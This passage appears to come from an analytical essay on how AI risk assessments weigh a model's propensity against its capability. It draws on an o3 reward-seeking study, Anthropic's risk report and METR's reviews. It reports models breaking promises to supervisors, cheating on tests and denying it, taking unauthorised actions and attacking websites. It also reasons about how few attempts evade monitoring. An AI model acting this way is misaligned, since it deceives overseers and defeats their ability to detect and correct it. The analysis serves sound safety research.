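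In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

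The researchers did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The documents put OpenAI's leaders at odds with the grader because a model that read only about the grader might have inferred that the leaders or OpenAI's users wanted the same thing, and acted to please them.

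A later version might simply absorb documents better, so Højmark and colleagues also set other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, against each other over harmless matters like which quotation marks to use in code. Those gaps changed little during training, while the gaps in favour of the grader grew. They had first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. It did worst with the model trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader in three of four tests.

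These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe a model that OpenAI released. The growth was also clear in some coding tests and doubtful in others. The late version broke its promise in 9 or 87 percent of runs, depending on what it had learned about the grader, so a single figure for its honesty would mean very little. The study also supports the worry that cheating reflects something broader. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy that others had trained to cheat. In one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the copy.

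A trait can spread through training without anyone intending it. Suppose a model takes some shortcut in 10 percent of its attempts. Attempts with the shortcut succeed 80 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. If each round of training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success, the share with the shortcut after one round is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 15%

It passes 50 percent after five rounds and 90 percent after ten. Real training is far less tidy, but it also tends to make whatever accompanies success more common.

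Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make models rely more on tracking the grader, because that strategy scores well in many environments. More varied training could strengthen the effect. If a developer spreads the same amount of training over a hundred kinds of task instead of ten, a trick that works on only one kind gets a tenth of the practice, while working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them and gets as much practice as before. This would be a problem for developers, because varied training is also a standard remedy for narrow bad habits. The o3 results fit this argument but do not test it, since the researchers followed one training run and did not change how varied it was.

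### Declarations and conduct

Governments can usually declare peaceful intentions without giving anything up, which is why the Soviet signature on the biological weapons treaty and Hitler's assurances to Chamberlain were misleading. A model's statements about itself deserve similar suspicion. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The comparison is imperfect, because a government that lies about its plans knows what they are, while a model may give a false account of its conduct without having an accurate one.

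Tests of conduct are much better evidence than declarations. With tests, Højmark and colleagues could also give two copies of a model opposite beliefs and see what each one did. Students of foreign governments can't make such comparisons, because nobody can rerun the summer of 1939 with Hitler convinced that Britain would fight.

Tests also allow many more trials than the record of unbuilt doomsday weapons, which covers only 331 state-years. If a model behaves well in all 100,000 runs of a test, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior at 0.003 percent per run. That is low enough for most purposes but far too high for a catastrophe that needs to happen only once, because a model that met the same situation ten million times in use could still misbehave 300 times.

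Those runs are also less informative than their number suggests because, like successive years of one government, they are not independent. If they all come from 25 scenarios, they may be a poor guide to how the model would behave in a twenty-sixth, and nobody can safely build a realistic scenario in which a model has the means to kill everyone. The estimate also applies to only one version of a model. A developer that cites a propensity in a risk report has to measure it again after the next round of training, whereas a foreign ministry can study the same government for years.

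## How AI risk assessments combine propensity and capability

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues from other AI companies and universities proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers run two kinds of tests on powerful models. Tests of dangerous capabilities would show whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example by attacking computer systems or helping someone acquire weapons, and alignment tests would show whether it was inclined to cause such harm.

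Shevlane and colleagues used a model's capabilities to determine how much evidence about its propensities a developer had to produce. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if it was capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned (not behaving as its developers intended). Good alignment results could not take a capable model out of this class, but a developer would need to show them, along with strong controls against misuse, before releasing it.

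### What triggers the rules

Most of the rules that AI developers have written start with capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement according to what a model can do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels". Even its approach to misalignment starts with a model's ability to reason its way to undermining human control. Whether a model crosses these thresholds therefore depends on its abilities, not on whether it is inclined to cause harm.

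The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, pays more attention to propensity. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Besides capabilities, its list of sources of systemic risk includes propensities such as power-seeking, resisting changes to goals and colluding with other AI systems. Developers who sign the code must define tiers of risk and use them to decide whether a model is acceptable. The tiers must be based on capabilities and may also include propensities. A signatory can therefore study a model's propensities but leave them out of its tiers.

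Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, commits it to reporting regularly on the risks from its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updates two thresholds in the policy, neither of which depends on what a model is disposed to do. The threshold for biological and chemical weapons is whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. The threshold for automated research is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning, not as evidence that the danger has arrived.

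Capability works well as a threshold because developers can measure it against a fixed standard. One of Anthropic's tests measures what share of the company's past technical problems a model can diagnose. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent, and its best model in July 2026 scored 62.8 percent. Nobody has a comparable scale for propensity. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic therefore rated automated research by comparing the model's abilities with those of its engineers, but rated alignment directly as a level of risk.

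People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with access to extensive private data from Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

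### A person's intent or the system's

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered models as of summer 2025, explains that the company's safety policy had so far come into force mainly because of human misuse. The policy also included commitments on risks from a model's own behaviour, to take effect once a model passed a capability threshold.

In misuse, a person has the harmful purpose and the model supplies some of the missing capability. The relevant propensity is the model's tendency to comply, and developers test how much it helps a person who asks. In misalignment, the harmful behaviour starts with the model, and the user may have asked for something harmless. A developer can limit misuse by screening customers, blocking certain requests and closing accounts, but these measures do little about a misaligned model that the developer's own staff use every day.

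The developer also knows much less about its users than about its model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for about eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms Anthropic used for human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Suppose that one person in 100,000 wants everyone dead, the figure invented earlier for the whole population. The chance that at least one of the 50,000 did would then be about 39 percent. Any vetting would lower this figure, and such a person would still have needed a model able to make up for whatever he lacked. With the filters off, the risk depended almost entirely on who those people were and how much the models could help them.

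A company that lets anyone download its model has even less control over who uses it. The Chinese developer Moonshot responded by reducing its model's hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. This protects equally against all users, including those whose intentions nobody could have discovered, and it still works after release, when Moonshot can no longer watch how people use the model.

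But the protection was modest. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement between the two versions. Much of a model's hacking ability seems to come from general programming skill, which Moonshot is unlikely to want to remove. Reducing hacking ability also affects people who use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

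Misuse and misalignment can overlap. A person could deliberately train a model to have a harmful disposition, which would then operate without further instruction. The model would be misaligned, but a person would have delegated the intent to it, as a Soviet leader would have done by switching on Perimeter.

### How Anthropic divides the harm

The longest argument in the 186-page August report is about misalignment. It covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. The threat is that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic lists eight pathways, which also include passing flaws on to future models, operating outside the company's control and undermining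 decisions in major governments. None of these would kill anyone directly, so the report is mostly about how a model could contribute to a later disaster.

Anthropic defines misalignment without deciding whether a model has intentions. The definition applies to a particular computation that a model performs in a particular context. The computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with Anthropic's published principles for the model. It can be misaligned even if nobody can observe it. Honest mistakes do not count, but harm from a misaligned computation counts whether or not anything intended it.

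The risk is the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after any mitigation. Anthropic divides most of it among three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that the company has reason to think its models have. The other two are unknown and severe. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training and testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic then breaks down the risk from each kind in the same way:

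Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

Only the first factor is strictly a probability. The second is an amount of harm, which depends on both what the model could do and what it would try to do. The third describes how well people and software limit the damage. Anthropic defends its estimates in a series of numbered claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction left unmitigated |
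|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Claim 4 covers this and the next factor together | Low in combination with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but it helps only if someone can measure the factors. Anthropic rates them in words instead of numbers, and Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. Without them, nobody can calculate "high" times "low" times "low". The table is still useful for finding which judgement each row depends on most. The row for known misalignment, which is common, depends on the harm being small, while the row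 for pervasive misalignment, which could do great harm, depends on it being very unlikely.

### Which claims depend on what

Claim 2 is mainly about propensity. Anthropic thinks the bad behaviour it has seen came from models trying to do well at their tasks, with no further harmful aim. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's July challenge, in which Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions. That is a serious omission from an argument about how Mythos 5 misbehaves.

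Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, also concerns propensity, and Anthropic supports it with four kinds of evidence. Earlier models with similar training had shown no such misalignment. Models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave did so conspicuously. Anthropic thought its training was unlikely to have produced a disposition that appeared only after release. It had also tested the models' alignment directly. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic became less confident in the evidence from models trained to misbehave. Mowshowitz accepts Claim 3 but thinks that models recognising tests could considerably undermine the evidence from direct testing.

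In Claim 4, Anthropic offers weaker versions of the same arguments for ruling out catastrophe from context-dependent misalignment. It also argues that a model would have to do many difficult things correctly to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. This capability argument would hold even if such a model wanted to cause a catastrophe.

Claim 1, that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", is also entirely about capability. Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit what they do. The claim does not put a value on any factor in the formula, but it supports most of the claims that do. Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and not found it. This is strong evidence if the search would have exposed a misaligned model, but much weaker if the model could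 have hidden its misalignment. Foreign governments' silence about secret weapons programmes raises the same problem. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Claims 5 and 6 are about mitigation. Much of Claim 5 rests on a chain of reasoning. A model attempting serious harm would probably have to try several times, some of those attempts would happen where Anthropic was watching, it would detect at least one, and it would then act. Suppose that a model needs ten attempts and that Anthropic notices each with a chance of 30 percent. If the chances are independent, all ten go unnoticed only

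0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

of the time. A better model that needs a single attempt goes unnoticed 70 percent of the time, although the monitoring is exactly the same. If the monitoring tends to miss the same kind of action every time, ten attempts may be hardly more conspicuous than one. A rise in capability can therefore increase the third factor as well as the second.

Mowshowitz finds the mitigation claims weaker than the claims about propensity. He points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations and attacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. He also rejects Claim 6, that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated. Such misalignment has already escaped detection, so he sees little reason to expect that anyone would have mitigated it. His objection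 seems right, and it makes that row of the table depend even more on Claim 3.

The last two claims concern what the formula leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees, partly because they mostly describe deliberate harm, whereas much of the damage in the events leading up to the Hugging Face attack was incidental. The objection is strong because, although Anthropic's definitions include unintended harm, a list made up mainly of sabotage gives an analyst little help in finding it. The side effects of nuclear war similarly went unnoticed for decades while planners looked only at their targets.

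In Claim 8, Anthropic sets aside misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, arguing that such a person would struggle to produce a dangerous model undetected and would be unlikely to want a catastrophe anyway. This is the familiar argument about human intent and capability, in a report that is otherwise about machines. Mowshowitz points out that it overlooks how a person might tamper with a model for some limited purpose and end up with something much worse than he wanted.

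### A rising estimate and a sceptical review

Anthropic's risk estimates have risen. Its 2025 pilot report put the risk that misaligned models would substantially contribute to a catastrophe at very low, "but not fully negligible". In April 2026, after a large jump in its models' capabilities, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. By August the estimate had risen to "low", a change the company attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz was inclined towards "medium".

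METR reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

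Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the data that METR received for its later review of automated research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A company would be unlikely to use a veto to make a review harsher, so the criticisms are probably the most reliable part.

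Anthropic and METR therefore reached the same rating for partly different reasons. Anthropic's case combines all three kinds of evidence, although Claim 1 makes much of it depend on capability. METR thought limited capability supported the conclusion largely on its own. The difference matters because limited capability is the one protection that developers are working hard to remove. A year earlier, when METR (2025) agreed with the pilot report that the risk of sabotage was very low, it also relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's models are now far stronger, and each improvement weakens that argument.

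### When success stops being unlikely

An example with invented figures shows what happens when that protection runs out. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model attempts something catastrophic at some point in a year. If it tries and nobody intervenes, it succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, and there is a 50 percent chance that nobody stops it. The chance of a catastrophe that year is

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000025, or 0.0025%

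Now the developer trains a more capable model with the same disposition and the same oversight. This one would succeed half the time.

| | Chance of an attempt | Success if not stopped | Chance of not being stopped | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.0025% |
| More capable model | 5% | 50% | 50% | 1.25% |
| With fewer attempts | 0.01% | 50% | 50% | 0.0025% |
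| With better oversight | 5% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0025% |
| With some of each | 0.25% | 50% | 2% | 0.0025% |

The risk has grown 500-fold, although the model is no more likely to attempt harm than before. The developer can return it to the old level by making attempts 500 times rarer, by stopping 999 attempts in every thousand, or by a combination such as the last row. Four of the five rows have the same score but describe very different situations. The original model attempts to cause a catastrophe in an average of one year out of twenty, and its score will stay low only while it remains incompetent.

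Limited capability can make the risk from a badly disposed model as low as the risk from a well-disposed one, so a low rating that rests on capability is not evidence of good alignment. METR's review suggests that Anthropic may be relying on such a rating. A rating of this kind also stops applying when the next model arrives, which is a good reason to state its cause alongside it.

The example treats the three figures as independent, but they probably are not. Mowshowitz expects behaviour to change suddenly as models improve, because a system that can judge its chances of success will avoid a strategy that is sure to fail but may adopt it once it might work. Tarsney's argument about power also implies that attempts would become more likely as their chances of success rose. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly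 with scale.

It would also be extremely hard to prove by testing alone that attempts are rare enough. If the more capable model has ten million occasions a year to make an attempt, keeping the yearly chance at 0.01 percent requires a chance of about one in a hundred billion on each occasion. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 billion independent test runs without an attempt to support that figure. Developers will need another way to show that the disposition is absent altogether, such as examining a model's internal workings or understanding what its training rewards. Anthropic's appeal to training in Claim 3 is an early argument of this kind.

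For misalignment, the most important factor changes as models improve. While a model clearly could not carry out a catastrophic plan, capability matters most, because the risk is small even if developers misjudge the model's propensity. METR placed the models of July 2026 at roughly this stage. Once a model could plausibly succeed, mitigation matters most, because developers can often improve monitoring and restrict access faster than they can establish what a model is disposed to do. But mitigation works only if people can detect and stop the model. If a model could reliably defeat their oversight, the third factor would be close to 1, and safety would depend almost entirely on propensity.

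Assessments of misuse follow a different sequence, because a developer with millions of users can assume that some of them have bad intentions. The useful questions are how much the model adds to what such a user could already do and whether the developer can prevent them from getting that help. A company that releases a model for download gives up most of its control over access, so capability remains the most important factor.

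Propensity may need more research than capability, even if capability matters more to today's risk. A developer can measure a new model's capabilities within weeks of training it, but nobody yet knows how to show that a capable model would almost never attempt a catastrophe. That research has to start while models are still too weak for the answer to matter much, because it may take longer than the next large jump in capability.
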